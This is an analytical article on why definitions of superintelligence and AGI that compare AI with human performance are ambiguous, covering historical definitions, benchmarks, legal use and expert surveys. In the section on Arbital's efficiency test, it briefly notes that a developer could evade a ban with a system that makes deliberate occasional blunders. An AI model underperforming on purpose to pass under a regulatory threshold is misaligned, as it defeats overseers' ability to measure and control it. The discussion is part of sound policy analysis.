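# Ambiguities in defining superintelligence by comparison with human performance

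## The definitions in use and the questions they leave open

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is far better than humans at most or all cognitive work. More precise definitions nearly always still require the system to outperform humans, and add a few words about which tasks and by how much. Such a definition, a human-comparison clause, takes its threshold from human performance, much as "taller than a house" takes a height from houses. Both are easy to understand, but neither can be used for measurement until someone specifies which human performance, or which house, is meant.

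For most of its history, the word "superintelligence" mattered mainly to mathematicians, philosophers and forecasters. It now also appears in petitions and company documents and, since 2025, in bills and draft treaties. The use of a related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), has spread in the same way. AGI usually means an AI system about as capable as humans across most cognitive work.

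### The main clauses, 1965 to 2025

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", an early definition that people still quote. He used it to argue that, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and those could design better ones again, in what he called an "intelligence explosion".

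In his forecast *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". His examples of fields were scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do much worse than a single brain at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), changed the comparison from the best human brains to "humans", describing an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

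In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter of principles for carrying out its mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". AGI has since become a term in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

The most demanding of the recent clauses appears in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures. The definition is not in the call itself but in a paragraph of context above it, which says that companies aim to build a superintelligence that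 can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement of the campaign, is on a web page dated March 2026, months after the launch. It describes superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks", which replaces "essentially all" with "most" and drops "significantly". I doubt many signatories would have cared about the difference, but a regulated company would.

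### Five blanks

Each of these clauses has the form "a system outperforms humans *H* on a share *q* of tasks *T* by a margin *m* under conditions *c*". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) makes much the same point about AGI, arguing that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort.

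Hardly anyone disputes, for example, that chess programs beat people at chess, but proving it would still require settling five things.

- **The humans (*H*).** A weak program beats beginners and loses to the club champion. The human baseline is whoever sits on the other side of the board, or the score that stands in for them, and it could also be several players who consult each other.
- **The tasks (*T*).** Winning a tournament game is one chess task. Explaining a blunder to a child is another, and so is spotting a cheat. Someone has to write the list.
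- **The share (*q*).** Suppose the list has ten entries and the program comes out ahead on eight. It passes if the quantifier, the word for how many, is "most", and fails if it is "all". With "essentially all" there is room for an argument.
- **The margin (*m*).** The program might win 51 games in 100, or all 100.
- **The test conditions (*c*).** These are the time, money, tools and help that each side gets.

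Good's 1965 definition of ultraintelligence does not specify the conditions under which machines and people are compared, although in the same paper he proposed changing the conditions of chess to make it a fairer test. He remarked that a machine could sometimes beat a grandmaster with an opening trap stored in its memory, which he called "a hollow victory". He suggested shuffling the back-row pieces before each game, which by his count gives 1,440 starting positions and makes memorised openings useless.

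The margin is also hard to specify because performance has several dimensions. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on *Superintelligence*, points out that a better baker may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones. On some tasks, no margin is possible. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Superintelligent* gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw. The entry therefore requires performance that is either better than all humans by a significant margin or optimal. Good's wording has no such exception, so on a strict reading a machine that can only draw at tic-tac-toe has not far surpassed *all* human intellectual activities.

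The form can also be put as a formula. Write $s_A(t,c)$ for the system's score on task *t* under conditions *c*, and $s_H(t,c)$ for the human baseline's score. The system meets the clause if

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\mathbf{1}\big[\,s_A(t,c)-s_H(t,c)\ge m\,\big]\;\ge\; q$$

The system qualifies if it leads by at least *m* on at least a fraction *q* of the tasks. This version weights every task equally and compares performance task by task, but a drafter might prefer to weight tasks by their value or compare overall performance. Here is how much of this form each clause supplies.

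| Clause | Humans (*H*) | Tasks (*T*) | Share (*q*) | Margin (*m*) | Conditions (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | "any man however clever" | "intellectual activities"; no list | "all" | "far"; no number | empty |
| Bostrom, 1998 | "the best human brains" | fields; three examples | "practically every" | "much smarter"; no number | empty |
| Bostrom, 2014 | "humans"; which ones is open | "domains of interest"; no list | "virtually all" | "greatly"; no number | empty |
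| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | "humans"; which ones is open | "economically valuable work"; no list | "most" | empty | "highly autonomous"; otherwise empty |
| Future of Life Institute, Statement, 2025 | "all humans"; singly or together is open | "cognitive tasks"; no list | "essentially all" | "significantly"; no number | empty |

The last column, on conditions, is the emptiest. Only OpenAI's definition implies a condition, since a "highly autonomous" system presumably has to do the work without a person's help, but it doesn't specify cost or speed. It is therefore unclear whether a system that matched a lawyer's work at a thousand times the lawyer's fee would count.

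In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on artificial superintelligence (ASI), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) ask on what tasks and compared to which humans a system must be "super". They put a detailed answer outside their scope but give an unusually specific informal one. The system must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They specify a date because people perform better with better tools, so the human standard would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, people could match any superintelligence by first building one and then giving it the task. Fixing the technology at 2010 rules this out, but nobody can run the resulting comparison.

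*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) comes closer to a procedure. It compares a system with teams of experts (or with the best existing automated systems) on a fixed set of tests, grouped into families, under the same price caps. For each family of *n* tasks the margin is the average lead divided by its standard error:

$$m = \frac{\bar{q}_A-\bar{q}_H}{\mathrm{sd}/\sqrt{n}}$$

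Here $\bar{q}_A$ and $\bar{q}_H$ are the average quality of the system's and the experts' work, and sd is how much the lead varies from task to task. The system wins a family if *m* reaches a chosen value such as 2. Superintelligence requires winning every family and meeting other conditions, including some on self-improvement.

That fills all five blanks, but the margin is a poor measure of how far ahead the system is. The standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so *m* mainly measures how sure one can be that the system is ahead. Whoever chooses the number of tasks can therefore decide whether a system with a small lead passes. If a system has an average lead of 1 point, with a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks, then on 100 tasks *m* is 1 and it fails. On 400 tasks of the same kind, *m* is 2 and it passes.

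### AGI and superintelligence

AGI usually refers to a lower threshold than superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues place AGI at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence above the level of large collectives of experts. They leave a wide range between the two, and concede that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence.

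Other authors draw the lines elsewhere. The Charter's AGI must *outperform* humans, not just match them. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*, a web page that was up in April 2024, described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence but lacks his "greatly". In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt applies nearly the same standard as the Charter to superintelligence, defining it as AI agents that can generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities.

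The overlap exists even within the Future of Life Institute. Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, argues in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* that people differ too much at any given kind of work for there to be a single "human level". He defines "full" AGI as the ability to perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and reserves "superintelligence" for systems that go further and outperform collective human expertise. But a system well above every top expert on essentially all tasks would be full AGI by his definition and would also seem to meet the clause in the Statement. A law that allowed AGI as Aguirre defines it and banned superintelligence as the Statement defines it could therefore allow and ban the same system.

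The companies are not converging on an answer either. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restates OpenAI's mission in terms of AGI and warns against a few companies controlling superintelligence, but defines neither term.

### From a book to a law

The gaps in the early definitions did not affect the arguments their writers made. Good's argument requires only that the list of tasks include machine design. Bostrom's 1998 forecast rested on the computing power of a human brain, which he put between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. From this he calculated that matching hardware would arrive between 2004 and 2024. The two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, so whether the brain belongs to an average person or a brilliant one hardly matters. Genewein and colleagues openly defend their own vagueness. They argue that intelligence lies on a continuum, and that to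 study the routes from AGI to superintelligence they need the two to be well apart, but not an exact threshold for either.

The continuum is a problem for law because a ban attaches consequences to one side of a line. Companies have a strong incentive to build right up to that line, and someone must then decide whether a particular system has crossed it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) identifies the lack of empirical grounding for AGI as an obstacle to effective governance. Aguilera Briones illustrates how far a verdict can depend on the definition by testing a claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on a psychological profile of abilities, on efficiency at learning new skills, or on a ladder of capability levels. Economic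 definitions gave no result without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so this is more an illustration than a finding, as Aguilera Briones acknowledges. Anyone drafting a law must also address the paper's question of who may certify that a system meets the definition, and whether they profit from the answer.

It matters a great deal whether that person is a judge or an inspector. A court normally decides a dispute after the fact. The parties bring evidence about a system that exists, call experts and challenge each other's tests, and the judge can take months to decide. If the clause does not specify the humans or the conditions for the comparison, the judge can interpret it in light of the purpose of the contract or statute. If the evidence is inconclusive, the party with the burden of proof loses.

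An inspector has to decide on the spot or in advance, for instance whether a company may begin training a new model. For that the inspector needs a procedure that someone wrote down beforehand, and preferably one that ends in a number. Food safety has both kinds of decision. An inspector reads the thermometer in a restaurant's fridge, while a court that hears a poisoning claim a year later listens to doctors. "Significantly outperform all humans" would give the lawyers in a courtroom plenty to work with, but there is no thermometer for it. (Courts sometimes have to act in advance as well, when someone asks for an order to stop a project, and then they take on much of the inspector's problem.)

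Timing is especially awkward for the Statement because it asks for a prohibition on *development*, while a human-comparison clause describes how a finished system performs. Nobody can test that performance until the system exists, and by then the developer has already broken the prohibition. An inspector would have to forecast the result from earlier models or use something measurable beforehand, such as the computing power that a training run will use. In the second case, the substitute measure would determine what is prohibited, and the clause would only explain why. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty draft, avoids the forecast by presuming that unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence.

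In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. This trigger can apply before the system exists, but the forecast still depends on the Charter's ambiguous definition of AGI. Two forecasters who agree on all the technical facts can disagree about whether the odds are better than even because they mean different things by "most economically valuable work", a phrase in that definition.

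## What the wording can mean: humans, tasks and quantifiers

A machine can meet the description "outperforms all humans" on one reading and fail it on another, even if everyone agrees on every test score. For example, suppose Anna is a translator, Ben is a bookkeeper and Clara is a doctor, and each has also tried the other two jobs. Performance in each job is scored out of 100.

| | Translation | Bookkeeping | Diagnosis | Average |
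|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 95 | 60 | 50 | 68.3 |
| Ben | 55 | 90 | 65 | 70.0 |
| Clara | 60 | 55 | 92 | 69.0 |
| Median person at each task | 60 | 60 | 65 | 61.7 |
| Best person at each task | 95 | 90 | 92 | 92.3 |
| Machine | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85.0 |

### Three readings of "all humans"

The machine beats the median person at every task by at least 20 points. Its average score is also higher than those of Anna, Ben and Clara, none of whom averages above 70. But at every task, somebody does better than the machine.

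On the best-per-task reading, the machine has to beat whoever is best at each task. It loses to Anna in translation, Ben in bookkeeping and Clara in diagnosis. On the single-rival reading, it has to beat each person's overall performance, and it does so by at least 15 points. On the collective reading, it has to beat the three of them working together. Their individual scores don't show how well they would do as a team, so someone would have to test them together. If they give each task to whoever does it best, the team scores 95, 90 and 92, and the machine loses again. But teams also waste time and overrule their best member. If that lowers each score by ten points, the team scores 85, 80 and 82, and the machine ties once and wins twice. The three might also do better together than any of them does alone.

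The gap between the best-per-task and single-rival readings can come from nothing more than word order. Start with the people: whichever person one picks, the machine wins two tasks out of three, so it beats every human at most tasks. Now start with the tasks: there is not one at which it beats every human. In symbols, with $s_A(t)$ for the machine's score at task *t* and $s_h(t)$ for person *h*'s, the two claims are

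$$\forall h\ \ \text{Most}\,t:\ s_A(t)>s_h(t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{Most}\,t\ \ \forall h:\ s_A(t)>s_h(t)$$

Replacing "most" with "essentially all" doesn't remove the ambiguity. If there are 1,000 tasks and 1,000 specialists, each unbeatable at a different task and mediocre at the rest, a machine that comes second at everything beats every individual at 999 tasks but is the best at none. The *Statement on Superintelligence* speaks of outperforming "all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This machine qualifies if it is compared with each human separately across all the tasks, but not if a task counts only when the machine beats everyone at it. The example is artificial, but the problem is real because people do specialise.

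Another weakness of the single-rival reading is that "overall performance" depends on how the tasks are weighted. The averages in the table weight the three tasks equally. If translation carries more than three quarters of the weight, and the other two tasks split the rest evenly, Anna scores higher overall than the machine, and an agency that mostly sells translations would be right to prefer her.

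"All humans" also leaves open who is in the comparison. Good's "any man however clever" could easily include people who are dead or not yet born. Suppose a better machine scores 96 at everything and so passes the best-per-task reading. If a prodigy then scores 97 in translation, the machine no longer passes, although it hasn't changed. In a population of millions, one prodigy can raise the maximum a lot while hardly changing the median.

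### Counting and weighting tasks

Whether a machine beats people at "most tasks" depends on how the tasks are divided. Suppose it wins at six tasks on a list of ten, and "legal work" is one of the four it loses. If someone splits legal work into research, drafting, negotiation, advice and advocacy, and the machine loses all five, it has won only 6 of 14 tasks, or 43%, and no longer beats people at most of them. If someone had instead split one of the tasks it won into five that it also won, it would have won 10 of 14, or 71%. Work has no natural unit that settles how finely to divide it, and a company and its regulator would want to divide it differently.

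Weighting tasks by their value removes this trick, because splitting a task also splits its value. But weighting can reverse the result. If the six tasks that the machine wins account for 40% of wages, it wins most of the tasks but less than half of the value. The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's Charter fits both measures, since it could mean most kinds of paid work or most of the pay. Wage data can supply the weights, but wages are a flawed measure. For example, if machines make a task cheap, the wages for it fall and so does its weight, so a system's share of the total value could fall because it does the task well.

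### Tasks that fit the comparison badly

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is the standard example of a task with a ceiling, and Arbital's exception for optimal play covers it. Many other tasks have a ceiling that people have nearly reached. If the best speller gets 98 words out of 100, no machine can lead by more than 2 points, so a required margin of 5 points cannot be met. But a machine that averages 99.8 makes a tenth as many mistakes, which sounds like a large lead. Whether the margin is significant depends on whether one counts correct answers or errors. A definition that requires a lead on "essentially all" tasks allows for a handful of such cases, but a list of everyday mental work would contain a great many. Even the ceiling in noughts and crosses depends on what counts as part of the game, since, as Arbital points out, a machine trying hard to win a real game might sabotage its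 opponent.

Some tasks call for a human, such as recounting what giving birth was like or serving on a jury of one's peers. A machine can't outperform humans at these, for reasons that have little to do with ability. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", offer two principles that help. They would judge a system by what it can accomplish rather than how it does so, and by its potential rather than its actual use. Weighing evidence would then count as a task, but holding a seat on the jury would not. A eulogy is harder to classify. If its value lies partly in the fact that a son wrote it for his father, anyone drafting a definition has to decide whether the task is only to produce the text or also requires being the son.

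Other tasks have the opposite problem, because no human can do them. Morris and colleagues suggest a superintelligence might decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals, and they count this as outperforming all humans by definition. Adding such tasks to a list is therefore an easy way to raise a machine's share of wins. If ten were added to the earlier ten, a machine that can do them would go from 6 wins in 10 to 16 in 20.

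The word "cognitive" has no agreed boundary either. Morris and colleagues take it to mean non-physical, and they include metacognitive skills such as learning a new task or knowing when to ask for help. They suspect that OpenAI also meant to exclude robotics, on the rather thin evidence that it closed its robotics division in 2021. But *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also from Google DeepMind, lists control of a body or robotic actuators among the cognitive abilities testers should consider. The papers also disagree about speed. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes it one of ten cognitive domains and includes reaction times and the ability to draw circles quickly with a mouse. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* treats speed separately from its ten cognitive faculties because speed also depends on hardware and networks.

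Whoever drafts the definition must also decide which tools the humans may use. Morris and colleagues leave open whether people may have help from AI, and suggest that the answer could vary by task. They argue that a self-driving car is best compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is who would otherwise be driving. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes giving people the same tools as the system. Both rules are sensible, but under either one the human baseline changes as the tools improve.

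Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara have an assistant that scores 80 on every task, and each uses it wherever it does better than they do. Anna now scores 95, 80 and 80, which averages exactly 85, so the machine no longer beats her. If people may use the machine itself, it can never beat them, because they can hand in its answers.

Genewein and colleagues avoid this by limiting the humans to the technology of 2010. They also consider another test, in which a system counts as superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it makes almost no difference to its performance. They prefer not to use this test. It is harder to pass, perhaps much harder, if people can amplify their abilities with AI for a long time. They also think it could lead people to conclude, mistakenly, that humans would be obsolete, when it would still take humans to get useful results from the system.

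### Three attempts to fill the blanks

Arbital grades performance one domain at a time. The grades, from lowest to highest, are subhuman (worse than most humans), par-human (about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others), weakly superhuman (better than all humans most of the time and better than most humans all of the time), strongly superhuman (better than all humans by a significant margin) and optimal. A superintelligence must reach one of the top two grades in every cognitive domain.

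The machine easily beats Ben and Clara at translation, so it is well above par-human. But Anna beats it, and if she does so reliably, it is not better than all humans most of the time. It then falls into a gap between par-human and weakly superhuman. This gap is awkward because a developer would build such a system, better than nearly everyone but not the best, on the way to superintelligence.

The same entry contains a test that needs no list of tasks. It expects a superintelligence to be "efficient" relative to every human and every human group. Nobody should be able to guess the direction of its errors, and nobody should be able to think of a plan that serves its goals better than its own. If the system follows a plan $\pi_0$, and a person can find a plan $\pi_1$ for which

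$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid\pi_0]<\mathbb{E}[U\mid\pi_1],$$

where *U* measures how far the system gets what it is after, that by default refutes the claim that the system is superintelligent. An inspector could use this to show that a system falls short, but hardly to show that it doesn't, since a failed search for a better plan might only mean that people searched badly. As a legal test it would also be easy to cheat. A developer who wanted to stay on the right side of a ban would need a system that makes the occasional obvious blunder.

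Morris and colleagues rate AI systems against percentiles of human performance. "Emerging" systems are equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" (originally "Virtuoso") the 99th. "Superhuman" means outperforming 100% of humans, and a general system at that level is an artificial superintelligence. A system is assigned the level it reaches on most tasks, though it may do better on some.

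This is an improvement because it replaces "humans" with a number and a reference group, namely adults who have the relevant skill. A test of English writing, for example, counts only people who are literate and fluent in English. That works well enough for English. In the example, the machine beats two of the three people at each task, which makes it Competent. But suppose that anyone who scores below 70 lacks the skill. Anna is then the only translator, Ben the only bookkeeper and Clara the only doctor, and the machine does worse than each of them at their task. It drops to Emerging, although only the definition of who counts as skilled has changed.

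Using the general population avoids that decision but creates another problem. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* compares systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. The paper uses this sample for broad faculties such as memory or attention, which it suits, but it would be nearly useless for specialist skills. If one adult in 200 can read Sanskrit, a system that reads it worse than any of them is still at the 99.5th percentile.

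At the top of their scale, Morris and colleagues describe a superintelligence as doing a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, which is the best-per-task reading. They don't require it to beat the best human by any particular margin. A system at the 99th percentile of a million programmers still has about 10,000 programmers above it, so the last step on the scale is larger than it looks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* mentions beating the best person in the sample as a stronger test, but notes that the uncertainty in a maximum score is hard to estimate, which is one of several limits on what a sample of people can show.

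Morris and colleagues deliberately leave the share of tasks unspecified. They expect it to be very high but below 100%, because individual humans are generally intelligent without being consistent at everything. They call the exact figure an open research question and want a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. That is good scientific practice, but in a statute it would let the testers move the legal threshold. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) offers graded levels of generality instead. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that "Levels of AGI" treats generality as a choice between narrow and general. One of their levels requires an agent to operate successfully across the majority of human cognitive task domains, but what counts as a majority again depends on how someone divides up the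 domains.

The levels can also make the Charter's definition of AGI look more precise than it is. Morris and colleagues match that definition with Exceptional, the 99th percentile, but the Charter's wording doesn't require this. A system at the 60th percentile does better than most of the people it is compared with, so one could say that it outperforms humans. Still, Tarassenko said in *Superintelligent AI Debate*, a House of Lords debate of January 2026, that the paper by Morris and colleagues had the best definition of superintelligence.

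Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to defining a score that someone could calculate, but they do so for AGI; for superintelligence, they repeat Bostrom's 2014 definition. They define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on a century of research into how test results correlate. The list has ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each is worth 10%, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

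The overall score depends a good deal on how the domains are weighted, and Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights would be reasonable. GPT-5 got 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the 70 points for the other seven domains. If the first three domains count for 20% each and the other seven share the remaining 40%, its score rises from 57% to 74%. An average can also hide a serious gap. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall and 0% on long-term memory storage, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of domain scores.

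*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines domain scores in a way that makes weaknesses count for more. With $s_i$ for the score in domain *i*, as a fraction of the points available there, the overall score is

$$\mathrm{AGI}_p=\Big(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}s_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

Setting *p* to 1 gives the ordinary average. With a lower *p*, strong domains compensate less for weak ones. On the published figures for GPT-5, *p* = 1 gives 57% and *p* = ½ gives 49%. As *p* approaches 0, the score falls to zero because GPT-5 got no points for long-term memory storage. A legislator who adopted the ten domains would also have to choose a value for *p*, which can't be determined from psychology.

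The human baseline is more demanding than it sounds. A score of 100% means mastery in every domain, which Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish from merely having a college degree, so many well-educated adults would presumably fall short of AGI. Aguilera Briones credits the definition with a precise reference class, but finds it unclear whether a system must do more than perform well when prompted. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so that a developer can't simply train on the answers. Grading is therefore partly a matter of judgement, and they accept that different people may arrive at different scores. This is a bigger problem for two inspectors who grade the same system at 96% and 100% than for readers of a research paper, who can decide whose grading they trust.

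### Leaving humans out

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define intelligence without comparing anything with people. An IQ score places a person relative to a larger group. Legg and Hutter thought a relative score like this would work badly for machines, because some could be many orders of magnitude better than others and progress would keep changing the distribution, so they wanted an absolute measure. Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote "Levels of AGI".

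They imagine an agent that acts in an environment, observes what happens and receives rewards. An environment is roughly a task, and its rewards add up to at most 1. Write $V_\mu^\pi$ for the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. Its universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

The sum runs over *E*, the set of all environments that have such rewards and that a computer could simulate. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another counts for about a thousandth as much.

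Legg and Hutter need weights because there are infinitely many environments and they can't all count equally. They give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also fits these four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. The measure gives sensible rankings in some easy cases. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that records which actions led to rewards scores higher because it learns a little in almost every environment.

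The most obvious drawback is that nobody can calculate the score. It depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which is not computable, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge, so one can only approximate it. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

The weights are also not entirely neutral, because *K* depends on the programming language used to write the shortest program. Changing the language changes *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for any reasonable choice. But the bits are in an exponent, so a difference of 20 can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects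 the appeal to Occam's razor. A more practical objection to using the measure in a law is that it gives very little weight to abilities such as persuading voters or designing a virus, because they are exercised in a complicated world.

Even a perfect measure would need a threshold for superintelligence, and the formula for $\Upsilon$ doesn't provide one. The natural way to choose a threshold is to estimate what people would score and go well above it, which brings back the human comparison. Genewein and colleagues, who use the measure only as a loose guide, suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict it to tasks of current and future human interest. That would again require a list of tasks, this time of those that interest humans.

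### Whether there is a "human level"

Aguirre objects that people differ too much for there to be a single "human level". He also points out on the Keep the Future Human site that intelligence has many dimensions, which may combine differently in machines than in people. Even if one fixed a human level for each ability, a machine would be far above that level in some abilities and well below it in others.

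The table supports both points, since no one person in it has all three median scores (60, 60 and 65) or all three best scores (95, 90 and 92). Aguirre similarly says of his own definition of full AGI that no human has that kind of intelligence, and that a large collection of top experts would have it if one could combine them.

But a baseline doesn't have to describe a real person. Statisticians can report an average of 1.6 children even though nobody has 1.6 children. The objection is strong against a clause that says only "human level", because the drafter has wrongly assumed that there is a fact about what that level is. It is weaker against "all humans", which at least refers to a definite set of people, and weaker still against a stated percentile. Aguirre himself goes on to define several thresholds, on the grounds that they mark important changes in how AI affects society. Even for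 superintelligence he leaves the margin open, since the lead could be in generality, quality, speed or something else.

### Clear extreme cases

The best defence of a vague clause is that its vagueness does no harm in clear cases. Suppose the machine in the example scores the same number, *x*, on all three tasks. If *x* is below 70, the machine fails both the single-rival and the best-per-task readings. If *x* is above 95, it passes both, and it also beats a team that only divides up the work. The two readings give different results only when *x* is between 70 and 95. Someone who worries about machines that are vastly better than people at everything can reasonably reply that they don't mean a machine that scores 85.

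When critics attacked the *Statement on Superintelligence*, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, similarly argued that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The policy writer Dean Ball, who had already objected that any workable version of the *Statement* "would not feel nice to sign", replied that child labour rules are far easier to implement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the *Statement* and recounts the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, accepts that the rules are easier to implement but doubts that this is relevant.

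Borderline cases matter for a ban on developing superintelligence because the ban has to come before any clear case exists. When legislators restricted child labour, clear cases already existed. An inspector could find six-year-olds working in a mill and send them home while the argument about fifteen-year-olds continued. If a ban on superintelligence succeeds, inspectors will only ever see systems that are borderline or below.

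Mowshowitz's reading partly deals with this. He takes the *Statement* to prohibit any action with a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence. The inspector would then have to estimate the probability of something that has no agreed definition, as with the trigger in OpenAI's Charter.

According to Arbital, many or most of the problems in making advanced AI safe seem likely to appear before full superintelligence. Morris and colleagues expect many of the concerns about extreme risks to emerge at their Exceptional level as well as at superintelligence, even though one in a hundred skilled adults can still outperform an Exceptional system.

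The defence also assumes that a system improves evenly across tasks, which real ones don't. Suppose a machine scores 99 in translation, 99 in bookkeeping and 40 in diagnosis. Its average of 79 is higher than any person's, and it is the best in the world at two of the three tasks, but it is worse at diagnosis than Anna, a translator. Its developer could reasonably argue that such a system has not met the definition, even if it is extreme in most of the ways that worry people.

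A drafter could instead draw the line at the bottom of the disputed range, which is 70 in the example. If a machine is equally good at everything, this would stop its development before either reading applied. But it would also stop a machine that scores 71 on every task and translates 24 points worse than Anna. The developer would correctly say that this machine does not outperform all humans.

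## Surveys and forecasts: how much the wording changes the answer

Putting two definitions to similar groups of experts and comparing their answers can show how much such differences in wording matter. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues, most recently for *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It asks when machines will outperform people at everything, defined as every task for some participants and every occupation for others.

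### Every task and every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Some gave dates for high-level machine intelligence, which means that machines without human help can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Others gave dates for full automation of labour, which is achieved when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups had to ignore anything for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as being accepted on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

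The 1,714 people who answered the question about tasks gave a 50% chance by 2047, while the 774 who answered the one about occupations gave the same chance by 2116. To keep the survey short, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of several topics in several parts of the survey, so it is unlikely that the optimists happened to get one question and the pessimists the other.

Neither date is the answer of a typical respondent. Each participant gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve $F_i$ to them, which gives participant *i*'s probability that the event will have happened by year *t*. They then averaged the curves:

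$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

The published date is the year in which the average probability, $\bar F(t)$, reaches 50%. If three people give probabilities of 90%, 30% and 30% that the event will happen by 2047, the average is 50%, although two of the three think it unlikely.

The gap between the two dates has appeared in every round. The first three rows below come from Grace and colleagues. The last comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

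| Survey | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance | Gap in years | Ratio of waiting times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

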